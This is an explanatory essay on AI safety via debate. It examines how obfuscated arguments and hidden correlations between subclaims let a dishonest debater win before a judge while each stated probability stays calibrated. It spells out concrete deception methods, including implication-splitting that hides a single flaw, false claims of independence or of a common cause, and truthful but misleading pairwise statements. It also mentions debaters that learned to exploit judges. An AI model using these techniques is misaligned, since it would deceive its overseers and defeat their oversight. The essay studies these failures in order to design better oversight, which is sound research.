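# Hidden correlations between subclaims in AI debates scored for calibration

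## Debate, subclaims and calibration scoring

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems argue for competing answers, a judge decides which won, and training rewards the winner. The judge may be a person or a model that imitates one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the proposal, which depends on the conjecture that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, both debaters do best by telling the truth, and a judge who knows far less than either can still reward the right answer.

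"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of objection and reply until they reach a statement the judge can settle, rather than listing every consideration. If both debaters are strong and have chosen their best arguments, that one line is evidence about all the lines they left out.

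Counting primes shows the mechanism more exactly. Alice states how many primes there are up to some huge number x. She also gives the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. They repeat this on the half Bob chose until they disagree about a single number, which takes about as many rounds as x has binary digits. The judge tests that number for primality and names the winner. Apart from that test, the judge only has to add and subtract.

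A debater breaks an argument into smaller statements called subclaims, and a subclaim small enough for the judge to check directly is called a leaf. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over computer code that works this way. One debater writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. They trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a library the live system uses. A judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

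*Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues also ran with people, at OpenAI in late 2019. The debaters argued over short, tricky physics puzzles before judges who knew less physics. One puzzle asked whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. In free-form debates, the dishonest side could dodge questions and steer attention away from its weak points. The researchers therefore required each argument to consist of two to four short claims. The debaters raised objections, the next round took up one disputed objection, and the judge's verdict on the final round decided the whole debate.

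Researchers have since trained models by debate, with mixed results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), debate kept the judge accurate through many training steps, while accuracy collapsed in a comparison run where an AI judge gave rewards without debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that other debaters learned to exploit the judge.

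### Flaws that nobody can locate

The prime-counting debate works because Bob always knows which half is wrong. The 2018 theory guaranteed this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits, and in *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can exploit them with what they called an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that such an argument contains a flaw, but neither can find it.

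Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that such a number is composite without revealing its factors, and nobody has published the factors of this one. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reported in September that a much smaller number in the same series had been factored, and that conventional computers still could not factor RSA-2048. Anthropic (2026) has since announced, jointly with OpenAI, weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, so RSA-2048 may not remain a suitable choice. The example works with any number that both debaters know is composite and neither can factor.

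Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she only needs to argue that no prime factor lies between 2 and the square root. She splits that range in two and makes two subclaims, that the lower part contains no factor and that the upper part contains no factor. Exactly one is false. Bob knows this but cannot tell which, because choosing correctly at every split would let him factor the number in about a thousand steps. He has to guess, and after one wrong guess he is in a range with no factor, where all of Alice's remaining subclaims are true. The debate then ends at a leaf that the judge checks and finds correct. There is one possible leaf for each candidate divisor, so the number of leaves has 309 digits, and only one leaf is false.

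(Barnes and Christiano's own version covers factors of every size, above and below a chosen point. That gives Bob a little too much help, since one prime lies below the square root and the other above it, and he can therefore name a false half at the first cut. Finer cuts restore the difficulty. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Alice divides the whole range into many intervals, at most two of her claims are false, and Bob has no better course than to check them all.)

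Bob can argue that a primality test declares the number composite and give a proof that the test is reliable. But Alice can answer that his proof contains a mistake that she can't locate. The judge now has two long arguments, each accused of containing a mistake that no one has located, and nearly every step sampled from either will be correct.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this case would defeat a real debate, because Bob could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in a short proof is easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. They worried more about their physics puzzles, where they had a general recipe for defending a false answer. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues that the subclaim holds and that it implies the answer, then defends each of those two statements in the same way. In a version they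 worked out in formal logic, two rounds of splitting leave four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. A third round lowers each subclaim's chance of being false to one in eight. The debater can continue until any given final subclaim is almost certainly true, even though the argument as a whole is certainly flawed.

It is less clear how often this would happen in practice. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats obfuscated arguments as the main way for debate to fail, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the appearance of such arguments in the physics debates as a sign that debaters may drift towards them unprompted. Barnes was more guarded, telling Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, in 2021 that the team had constructed such arguments and found them convincing but had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. Obfuscated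 arguments were no significant problem in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where debaters argued in free text about a passage and could quote from it. That setting is easier for debate because a quotation can often settle a point immediately. The worry is best founded for long arguments in which every step has to hold.

### From winning to scoring

An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. The rules must therefore let debaters state probabilities, and those probabilities may differ only slightly between debaters. In Barnes and Christiano's examples of honest physics arguments, the widest disagreement at any leaf was roughly 100% versus 96%. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

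A win-or-lose rule handles such numbers badly. If a subclaim has a 98% chance of being true, an honest debater says 98%, while a dishonest one might say 99.99%. The dishonest debater's figure is closer whenever the subclaim proves true, which happens 98% of the time, so training debaters to maximise their chance of winning will teach them to exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano's answer was to score the stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters the highest expected reward for reporting their true beliefs, and to train them for expected score. Training for expected score matters as much as the scoring rule, because a debater who still cared only about finishing ahead on each subclaim would go on saying 99.99%.

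Two proper scoring rules are standard. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the debater gave to the actual outcome. A debater who gives a subclaim a 90% probability scores ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105 if it is true and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.303 if it is false. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so the same 90% scores 0.01 if the subclaim is true and 0.81 if it is false. Lower Brier scores are better.

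For the Brier score, a line of algebra shows why honesty pays. If a debater believes p and reports r, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The debater cannot affect the last term. The first term is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for misreporting is instead the Kullback–Leibler divergence between belief and report. Barnes and Christiano named this "KL distance" as their rule and described it as the amount of evidence for one debater over the other.

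Suppose a debate contains a hundred subclaims like the one in the 98% example. Under the logarithmic score, the exaggerating debater gains about 0.02 over the honest one on each of the 98 true subclaims but loses about 5.3 on each of the two false ones, and so finishes about 8.6 behind. The Brier score also favours the honest debater, but only slightly, with a total expected penalty of 1.96 compared with 2.00 for the exaggerating debater. Obfuscated arguments consist largely of subclaims close to certainty, so a designer who wants to discourage false confidence in them has good reason to prefer the logarithmic score. The drawback is that a debater who says 100% and is wrong even once scores minus infinity.

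Both rules require an outcome, so someone has to audit the subclaim, that is, find out whether it is true, before anyone can score the probability.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated debater gives 90% to each of 200 subclaims, about 180 of them should be true. Calibration is measured over a set of statements, while a score is given to each one. If three quarters of all subclaims are true, a debater who says 75% every time is perfectly calibrated but tells the judge nothing about which ones to doubt. A proper scoring rule rewards both calibration and probabilities that separate true subclaims from false ones.

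### Two subclaims at once

So far we have considered one subclaim at a time, but an argument usually needs several to be true together. We can define the three kinds of probability involved using Alice's first cut of the factoring problem. Let L be her subclaim that there is no prime factor in the lower part of the range, and U her subclaim that there is none in the upper part. Suppose she has placed the cut so that, as far as anyone can tell, the factor is equally likely to be on either side.

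The marginal probability of a subclaim is its probability taken alone. Here L has 50% and U has 50%. A joint probability belongs to a combination. The chance that L is true and U false is 50%, the chance that L is false and U true is 50%, and the chance that both are true, which is what Alice's conclusion requires, is zero. A conditional probability is the probability of one subclaim given the truth or falsity of another: U has probability zero given that L is true, and 100% given that L is false. One rule connects all three:

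P(L and U) = P(L) × P(U given L) = 0.5 × 0 = 0.

If the two subclaims were independent, learning that L was true would leave U at 50%, and the joint probability would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The marginals are the same in both cases.

A debater who says 50% for L and 50% for U, over many numbers split this way, will be well calibrated on each, and no other pair of probabilities would earn a better expected score. Barnes and Christiano encountered this pattern and asked debaters to condition later answers on earlier ones. In prover-estimator debate, a later design by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the opponent assigns the probabilities. To judge either remedy, we first need to determine what a debater can still misstate when every individual probability is right.

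## What separate probabilities leave open

Suppose Alice splits the factoring range into 100 equally likely parts instead of two, and again claims that each part contains no factor. Each subclaim has a 99% chance of being true, and she reports that probability to the judge. Her conclusion that the number is prime requires all 100 subclaims to be true, but the chance of that is zero because exactly one is always false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also model obfuscated arguments as having one false subclaim among q, and have the opponent give each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false.

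Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 subclaims, each with a 99% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true depends on how their errors are related. If each subclaim reports a measurement from a different instrument, and each instrument has an independent 1% chance of being faulty, the chance that all the subclaims are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If one instrument took all 100 measurements, and a fault in it would make every reading wrong, the subclaims are either all true or all false, and the chance that all of them are true is 99%.

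In all three cases, one subclaim in the hundred is false on average. That average is the sum of the individual chances of being false, 100 × 1%, and dependence doesn't change it. Dependence changes how the false subclaims are spread over many such arguments:

| Argument | None false | Exactly one false | More than one false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring, 100 parts | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 separate instruments | 37% | 37% | 26% |
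| One shared instrument | 99% | 0% | 1% (all 100) |

An argument that needs every subclaim to be true fails if even one is false, and 99 more false ones make no difference. If each subclaim's probability is fixed, the argument is therefore most likely to hold when the errors occur together.

The first two rows look almost the same when subclaims are compared two at a time. Any two of Alice's subclaims are both true 98% of the time, compared with 98.01% if they were independent, and the correlation between them is −1/99. Together with the dependence among larger groups, this small difference lowers the chance that all 100 are true from 37% to zero. If the judge audits 98 of her subclaims and finds them all true, each of the other two has a 50% chance of being true, and if the judge then finds that one of those is true, the last is certainly false.

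Alice's 100 marginal probabilities leave much about the joint distribution open. The 100 subclaims can be true or false in 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, and a joint distribution assigns a probability to each. Statisticians call the set of all joint distributions with given marginals a Fréchet class, and Puccetti and Wang (2015) note in *Extremal Dependence Concepts* that it typically has infinitely many members.

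Puccetti and Wang also prove that one random draw is enough to produce any form of dependence, so a pointer that spins and stops at a random place on a circle can illustrate all three cases. Each subclaim has a region covering 1% of the circle, and is false if the pointer stops there. The marginals fix the size of each region but not its position. If the 100 regions are laid end to end, they cover the whole circle, and exactly one subclaim is false on every spin. If they all cover the same 1% of the circle, the other 99% is clear of them. For independence, the regions have to be scattered in small pieces. One way is to write the stopping point as a long decimal and call the first subclaim false if the first two digits are 00, the second false if the next two are 00, and so on.

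### The Boole–Fréchet bounds

The marginals do set limits on the joint probability. If n subclaims have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

These are the Boole–Fréchet bounds. They are implicit in George Boole's work of 1854, and Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in 1935.

The upper bound holds because all the subclaims can be true only when the least likely one is true. The lower bound comes from the average number of false subclaims, which is (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ), or n − (p₁ + … + pₙ). Whenever the argument fails, at least one subclaim is false, so the chance of failure can't be larger than this average. The chance that all the subclaims are true is therefore at least 1 minus the average, which equals p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1). If that is negative, the lower bound is zero.

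In Alice's case the probabilities add up to 99, and n − 1 is also 99, so the bounds are 0 and 99%. The factoring argument reaches the lower bound and the shared instrument reaches the upper one. Every value in between is also possible. Suppose a hidden lottery makes an argument the shared-instrument kind with probability w and the factoring kind otherwise. Each subclaim still has a 99% chance of being true, but the probability that all of them are true is 0.99w, which covers the whole range as w goes from 0 to 1.

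In *Joint Exclusivity*, a paper about insurance risks, Mohammed (2026) proves that n events with given probabilities can be arranged so that they never all happen together if and only if the probabilities add up to n − 1 or less. The example is exactly at this limit. If the 100 subclaims instead had probabilities of 99.1% each, the sum would be 99.1, and the argument would have to hold at least 10% of the time, however the flaws were correlated.

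Below the boundary, the flaws can no longer be mutually exclusive, because, as *High dimensional Bernoulli distributions* (2022) points out, events cannot be mutually exclusive when their probabilities add up to more than 1. At 98% per subclaim, the chances of being false add up to 2. Laid end to end, the regions go round the circle twice, so two subclaims are false on every spin, which is no better for Alice's conclusion than one.

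### Why separate scores ignore dependence

A short proof shows that a judge who scores each subclaim separately can't tell from the scores whether a debater has misdescribed how the subclaims are correlated.

Let xᵢ be 1 if subclaim i is true and 0 if it is false. The debater states a probability rᵢ and receives a score S(rᵢ, xᵢ), where S can be the logarithmic score, the Brier score or any other rule. The total is

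T = S(r₁, x₁) + … + S(rₙ, xₙ).

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are independent. Each term here involves only one subclaim, which is true with probability pᵢ, so

E[T] = Σ [pᵢ S(rᵢ, 1) + (1 − pᵢ) S(rᵢ, 0)].

The right-hand side contains only the marginal probabilities and the debater's reports of them. Alice's expected total is therefore the same whether the flaws in her subclaims are mutually exclusive, independent or share a cause. What she tells the judge about dependence doesn't enter the formula either, so she can call her 100 factoring subclaims independent, or claim that they are either all true or all false, without lowering her expected total. If she also gains something by persuading the judge of her conclusion, she benefits from a lie about dependence that helps persuade him.

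For 100 subclaims at 99%, the expected logarithmic total is

100 × (0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01) ≈ −5.60

in all three cases. The totals in individual debates do differ. In the factoring argument, Alice gets −5.60 every time. With the shared instrument, a debater gets about −1.0 in 99 debates out of 100 and about −460 in the other. Anyone who kept a record of many debates could notice the difference in spread, but a debater trained to maximise expected score has no reason to care about it.

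Auditing fewer subclaims doesn't help, because the expected total is still the same in all three cases. If the judge scores only five of the 100 subclaims, drawn at random, the expected total is a twentieth of the full one, about −0.28. The three cases also have equal expected totals if the judge gives some subclaims more weight than others, provided the weights don't depend on which subclaims turn out to be true. The proof assumes that the debater states each probability without learning or supposing anything about the truth of the other subclaims. Barnes and Christiano dropped that assumption when they asked for conditional answers.

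Weather forecasters have the same difficulty, since they commonly add up scores from many places and times. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) explain in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* that scores on single quantities cannot distinguish forecasts that differ only in dependence. The sum of such scores is proper for the joint forecast, meaning that the true distribution gets the best possible expected total. It is not strictly proper, because every other member of the Fréchet class, the set of joint distributions with the same separate probabilities, gets the same expected total. Separate scoring therefore gives a debater no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth about dependence.

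*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and a coin. One forecaster thinks each toss has a one-third chance of tails, independently of the rest. The other thinks the coin always lands the same way up, with a one-third chance that it always lands tails. Before the first toss, both give every future toss a one-third chance of tails, so a judge who scores those probabilities one by one must score the two forecasters equally. However, the first forecaster puts the chance of ten tails in a row at 1 in 59,049, while the second puts it at 1 in 3.

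A judge whose decision depends on all ten tosses together needs to know which forecaster is right. For this reason, *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark for machine-learning systems, measures predictions about ten inputs jointly as well as one at a time. Wen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for joint forecasts. Suppose a decision's reward is between 0 and 1, and someone chooses the option that looks best under a joint forecast. Their expected reward is at most √(2D) lower than if they had used the best joint forecast the data allow, where D is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts. The marginals alone provide no such guarantee.

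### The useful lie changes direction

Whether a debater wants subclaims to look connected depends on how they support the conclusion. For example, two subclaims might each have a 90% chance of being true. The conclusion might require both, or they might be two lines of evidence, either of which would be enough.

| How the two fail | Both true | At least one true |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 80% | 100% |
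| Independently | 81% | 99% |
| Always together | 90% | 90% |

Each row adds up to 180%. This follows from the identity

P(A and B) + P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B),

whose right-hand side depends only on the marginals. Any dependence that makes it likelier that both are true makes it less likely, by exactly the same amount, that at least one is.

When the conclusion needs every subclaim to be true, a dishonest debater hides that the flaws are mutually exclusive. Alice can raise the apparent chance of her conclusion from 0 to 37% by claiming that the 100 subclaims are independent, and to 99% by inventing a common cause for the flaws.

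When any one line of evidence would be enough to support the conclusion, she hides the fact that the lines fail together. Two lines at 90% both fail 1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if a shared cause always makes them fail together, so a false claim of independence makes the risk look ten times smaller than it is. The gap grows quickly as lines are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which would prevent an accident. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, all ten fail 10% of the time, the same rate as a single safeguard.

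The Boole–Fréchet bounds also apply to failures. The chance that all ten safeguards fail is between 0 and 10%, and independence puts it close to 0. If the judge assumes independence, the debater can therefore barely lower that chance any further. In Alice's argument, independence gives 37%, but the probability could be as high as 99%, so she can still raise it a lot by claiming that her subclaims share a cause.

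Separate probabilities can also lead a judge to prefer the wrong evidence. Wen and colleagues describe a service that recommends two films out of four and succeeds if the viewer enjoys at least one. There are two types of viewer, and the service doesn't know which type it is serving. The viewer has a 62% chance of liking each of two films and a 50% chance of liking each of the others. If the service recommends the two 62% films, there is about a 13% chance that the viewer likes neither. But one of the 50% films is almost certain to please only the first type of viewer, and the other only the second, so recommending both almost always succeeds. A judge choosing between two bodies of evidence could make the same mistake by comparing individual lines of evidence one at a time.

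Real arguments often mix the two structures, with a chain of necessary steps and several lines of evidence for each step. A dishonest debater then wants the steps to look connected and the lines of evidence to look separate. So to decide whether to be suspicious of a claim of independence or of a common cause, the judge has to know where in the argument it is being used.

Some claims about dependence are honest. If an honest debater's 100 measurements all come from one instrument, their argument is 99% likely to hold, but a judge who assumes independence will give it a 37% chance. The debater needs to tell the judge that the subclaims are either all true or all false, and Alice would like to say the same about hers. Under separate scoring, each debater's expected total is the same whether or not they say this.

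### The price of assuming nothing

The judge can assume nothing about dependence and rely on the lower bound. If the conclusion needs 100 steps and each has probability p, all of them hold with probability at least 1 − 100(1 − p). For this bound to reach 90%, p must be at least 99.9%, so each step can have at most a one in a thousand chance of being false, instead of one in a hundred.

Safety engineers use the same calculation. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on how to argue that a system is safe, recommends multiplying the confidences in the subclaims if the subclaims are independent. Otherwise, one can add up the doubts, where the doubt about a subclaim is 1 minus the confidence in it. The manifesto describes adding doubts as sound but often highly conservative.

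In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on part of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They gave the part's seven components illustrative confidences between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these gave about 17% confidence in that part as a whole. The doubts added up to 150%, so adding them guaranteed no minimum confidence. For the overall confidence to reach 95%, each component would need nearly the same confidence under either method, 99.27% by multiplying and 99.29% by adding doubts.

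Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but adding doubts does not require it, because the proof of the lower bound assumes nothing about dependence. The bound is exact when no two failures can occur together and slightly too low when failures are independent.

The two methods agree at 95% because independent failures rarely coincide when doubts are small, so adding the doubts gives almost the same result as multiplying the confidences. For 100 steps and a target of 90%, a judge who assumes independence needs 99.895% confidence per step, and one who assumes nothing about how the failures are related needs 99.9%. The cautious requirement is therefore only slightly stricter than the independent one, but it is much stricter than the 90% per step that would be enough if the steps shared a single cause of failure. Barrett and colleagues mention that the same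 staff, budget and research may lie behind several of their claims, in which case both methods could undervalue the argument.

The greater difficulty is reaching 99.9%. Barnes and Christiano doubted that judges could be even 99% confident about a leaf. Testing a debater's 99.9% also takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that fewer than one subclaim in a thousand is false, a judge would have to audit about 3,000 subclaims, drawn at random from many debates, and find none false. To show that fewer than one in a hundred is false, about 300 would be enough.

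Debate makes the requirement harder to meet because it splits claims into smaller ones. If a debater divides a step with 1% doubt into ten equally doubtful steps, each can have at most 0.1% doubt without weakening the guarantee. Barrett and colleagues observe that a more thorough safety case can get a lower figure because it contains more claims. In the full factoring argument, which has a leaf for every candidate divisor, guaranteeing 90% would require a probability with more than 300 nines at each leaf.

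Making no assumption about how the lines of evidence are correlated weakens the conclusion even more when any one line would be enough. The guaranteed chance that at least one holds is only the probability of the most likely line. Ten lines at 90% each guarantee 90%, the same as a single line, so the judge has no reason to value the other nine without some evidence about how their failures are correlated.

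## Three kinds of hidden dependence

Calibrated subclaims can have at least three kinds of hidden dependence. Exactly one subclaim may be false every time, all of them may be false together, or a group may be dependent as a whole even though every pair in it looks independent.

Suppose the judge audits one randomly chosen subclaim in each debate, and so never sees the results for two subclaims from the same debate. If the debates are unrelated and each subclaim is true 75% of the time, every possible list of audit results has the same probability under all three patterns as it would if the subclaims were independent. The judge therefore can't detect the dependence from these audits, however many debates they cover.

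### Exactly one flaw

Alice's factoring argument always contains one false subclaim because of a fact about numbers. Barnes and Christiano's formal-logic example is more worrying because a debater can use the same method to defend any false claim.

Call the false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and need not be related to F, then makes two subclaims, A and A ⇒ F ("A implies F"). Together they prove F. In logic, A ⇒ F is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the subclaims is false. If A is true, the false one is A ⇒ F, and otherwise it is A.

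The debater then defends each subclaim with two more, using new statements B and C:

- 1.1: B ⇒ A
- 1.2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- 2.1: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- 2.2: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Leaves 1.1 and 1.2 together prove A, and leaves 2.1 and 2.2 together prove A ⇒ F.

Suppose A is false. Then A ⇒ F is true, and so are 2.1 and 2.2, because an implication with a true conclusion is true. If B is true, 1.1 has a true premise and a false conclusion, so it is false, while 1.2 has a false premise and is therefore true. If B is false, 1.1 is true and 1.2 is false for the same reasons. When A is true, 1.1 and 1.2 are both true, and whether C is true determines in the same way which of 2.1 and 2.2 is false.

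| Case | False leaf | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A false, B true | 1.1 | 25% |
| A false, B false | 1.2 | 25% |
| A true, C true | 2.1 | 25% |
| A true, C false | 2.2 | 25% |

The cases cover every possibility and never overlap, so exactly one of the four leaves is false each time. Each leaf is true 75% of the time, but the four are never all true together. A judge who assumed the leaves were independent would multiply their probabilities and estimate the chance that all four are true as 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

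The leaves are equally likely to be false only if B is 50% likely when A is false and C is 50% likely when A is true. If B were 80% likely when A is false, leaf 1.1 would be false 40% of the time and leaf 1.2 would be false 10% of the time. Exactly one leaf would still be false, and a debater who said 60% and 90% for those two leaves would still be calibrated.

The debater defends A with "B ⇒ A" rather than simply with B because "B ⇒ A" can't be false when A is true. B could be false in that case, and the argument would then contain a false leaf on the A side as well as one on the other side. Splitting a true statement with "B ⇒ A" produces two true ones, and splitting a false statement produces one true and one false. The number of flaws therefore stays at one however often the debater splits. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves, each true about 99.9% of the time.

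Exactly one of the four leaves in each debate is false, but the debater tells the judge that the leaves are independent, or says nothing and lets the judge multiply their probabilities. Calibration is still perfect, because a thousand debates contain 4,000 leaves, and exactly 1,000 of them are false.

### A shared hidden cause

In the next pattern, a single background assumption fails in 1% of debates, and its failure makes every subclaim false. Suppose Alice argues that a town's water is safe and cites tests by five laboratories. Each subclaim is that one laboratory's reading is correct, and the judge goes with the majority. All five laboratories buy the reference solution for their instruments from the same supplier, and in 1% of cases the solution is bad and all five readings are wrong.

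Alice says the laboratories work independently. If they did, a majority (three or more) would be wrong together about once in 100,000 cases. Because they share a supplier, a majority is wrong once in 100 cases.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a short forum note, applies this pattern to an earlier version of prover-estimator debate, which used majority votes over several pieces of evidence. The note calls the shared cause a "blind spot" and points out that the same blind spot could underlie evidence in many parts of an argument, which is likely if one model, or a family of similar models, produced all the evidence. No expert has reviewed the note, but the construction is simple enough to check by hand.

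The note describes total failure as the worst case for a given correlation. If the judge knows only the error rates, a cause that spoils fewer readings at a time can do more damage. Three wrong readings are enough to make the majority wrong, and spoiling the other two adds nothing. If the cause spoils three of the five laboratories, chosen at random, it can occur in 1.67% of cases while each laboratory is still wrong only 1% of the time. With a very large number of laboratories, a cause that spoils a bare majority can occur in nearly 2% of cases.

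The debater is again calibrated. It gives each reading a 99% probability of being correct, and about 500 of the 50,000 readings in 10,000 debates are wrong. These errors occur five at a time, in about 100 debates. Over a shorter period the debater may even look too cautious, because 50 debates in a row have a 61% chance of containing no wrong readings, compared with 8% if the laboratories were independent.

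All this assumes that each debate has its own chance of a bad solution. If every debate rests on the same assumption, such as a physical theory that is either right or wrong, the subclaims will be true in all the debates or false in all of them. It may be reasonable to be 99% sure of the theory, but no series of debates will show the subclaims to be true 99% of the time.

### Dependence that no pair shows

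A staircase lamp has one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and is on whenever the two switches are in different positions. Suppose each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other. Consider three subclaims:

| Upstairs switch is up | Downstairs switch is up | Lamp is on | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | 25% |
| true | false | true | 25% |
| false | true | true | 25% |
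| false | false | false | 25% |

Each subclaim is true half the time. Any two are both true in exactly one row, or 25% of the time, as they would be if they were independent. For example, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help you predict whether the lamp is on. But the three are never all true, whereas three independent subclaims at 50% would all be true 12.5% of the time.

If the lamp were instead wired to be on when the switches match, each subclaim would still be true half the time and each pair would still be independent, but all three would be true 25% of the time. So the individual and pairwise probabilities only narrow the probability that all three are true to between zero and 25%, which is twice the 12.5% that full independence would give.

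The example is a variation on an old one. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, trace one of the earliest cases to the mathematician Sergei Bernstein, and derive the lowest possible chance that all the subclaims hold when every pair is independent. For a hundred subclaims, each with a 99% chance of holding, this minimum is just under 1%, compared with 37% under full independence.

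We can reach that minimum by mixing the two earlier patterns. In 99% of debates, let exactly one subclaim be false, chosen at random. In one debate in 10,000, let all hundred be false. In the remaining 0.99% of debates, let them all be true. Each subclaim is then false with probability

0.99 × 1/100 + 0.0001 = 0.01.

Two given subclaims are both false only in the debates where every subclaim is false, which happens with probability 0.0001. This equals 0.01², the probability if the subclaims were independent. Mutually exclusive flaws make it rarer for two subclaims to fail together, a shared cause makes it more common, and here the two effects cancel.

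Knowing that every pair of subclaims is independent helps a cautious judge little. Ramachandra and Natarajan prove that it reduces the worst-case chance that at least one subclaim is false by at most a quarter, compared with knowing only the separate probabilities.

Knowing that every group of three is independent would help much more. The chance that at least one subclaim is false is at most the sum of the individual chances of being false, minus the sum for all pairs, plus the sum for all triples. For the hundred subclaims that is

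1 − 0.495 + 0.162 ≈ 0.667,

so they all hold at least 33% of the time. A debater who hid dependence only in groups of four or more, and claimed full independence, could raise the apparent chance from 33% to 37% at most.

The debater can mislead the judge here without saying anything false. It can truthfully say that no two of the subclaims about the lamp and the switches are connected, and a judge who hears this will probably conclude, wrongly, that all three are independent. Long-run calibration stays perfect because each subclaim is true in half of all debates, and a record of how often each pair is true together would also match independence.

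### Ignorance and deceit

A debater who wrongly tells the judge that subclaims are independent may be dishonest, stating a joint probability they don't believe, or may have failed to notice the connection. Scoring each subclaim separately does not distinguish between the two cases.

Ignorance is a poor excuse when the debater knows that the conclusion is false. If the subclaims imply the conclusion, at least one of them must be false, so the chance that all are true is zero. In her factoring argument, Alice may not know where the flaw is, but she knows there is one.

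The debater could easily be unaware of the dependence between the laboratories. She may never have asked where they buy their reference solution, and in most debates nothing would prompt her to ask. Even a careful debater could miss the dependence between the lamp and its switches, because she would find no correlation if she checked every pair.

But a debater who doesn't know how subclaims are related has no grounds for calling them independent. Suppose Alice thinks the laboratories are equally likely to share a supplier or to be fully independent. Her honest estimate of the chance that the majority is wrong is the average of 1% and 0.001%, or about 0.5%, which is about 500 times the figure she would give if she claimed independence. To give the lower figure honestly, she would need to be nearly certain that the laboratories share nothing important.

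Training on separate scores probably won't correct this kind of ignorance, because a debater doesn't improve its score by finding out that all the laboratories use one supplier. Remedies that rely on asking debaters about dependence can also reveal only the dependence that debaters know about.

### Honest and obfuscated arguments can look the same

Suppose two arguments have a thousand steps each, and every step has a 99.9% chance of being true. In the honest argument, the steps are either all true or all false, depending on whether one well-tested method works. In the obfuscated argument, exactly one step is false, and it is equally likely to be any of the thousand.

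An opponent of either argument can say that one of its thousand steps is wrong but that they can't tell which. Only the opponent of the obfuscated argument is telling the truth. In both debates, the two sides agree that each step is 99.9% likely to be true. They disagree only about the probability that all the steps are true, which one side puts at 99.9% and the other at zero. If the judge audits 20 random steps, all 20 will be true 99.9% of the time in the honest argument and 98% of the time in the obfuscated one.

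Barnes and Christiano saw no reliable way to tell an honest long argument from an obfuscated one except to check enough steps of the honest argument to establish that none was wrong. But anyone who can check that many steps hardly needs a debate, because the debaters could write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them from beginning to end.

Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs of an obfuscated argument. They couldn't rely on whether its steps reflect how the debater reached the conclusion, because the steps of honest arguments often don't either. An expert who relied on intuition has to replace it with explicit steps that a layperson can follow. Length was no better a sign, because honest arguments were long too. When they drew out honest arguments about their physics puzzles, each had around 30 statements before they had expanded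 half of it, and an error in any one of many statements could have undermined the whole argument.

The form of the formal-logic construction doesn't show that a debater is being dishonest either. If F and A are both true, all four leaves are true, so an honest debater could present exactly the same formulas.

Bob could probably persuade the judge that somebody would have found any flaw in his short primality proof, but the honest side can't always do this. Barnes and Christiano note that some incorrect proofs have survived for years. Persuasion is even harder when the debater's confidence comes from having seen thousands of similar problems, because that experience is difficult to turn into an argument the judge can check.

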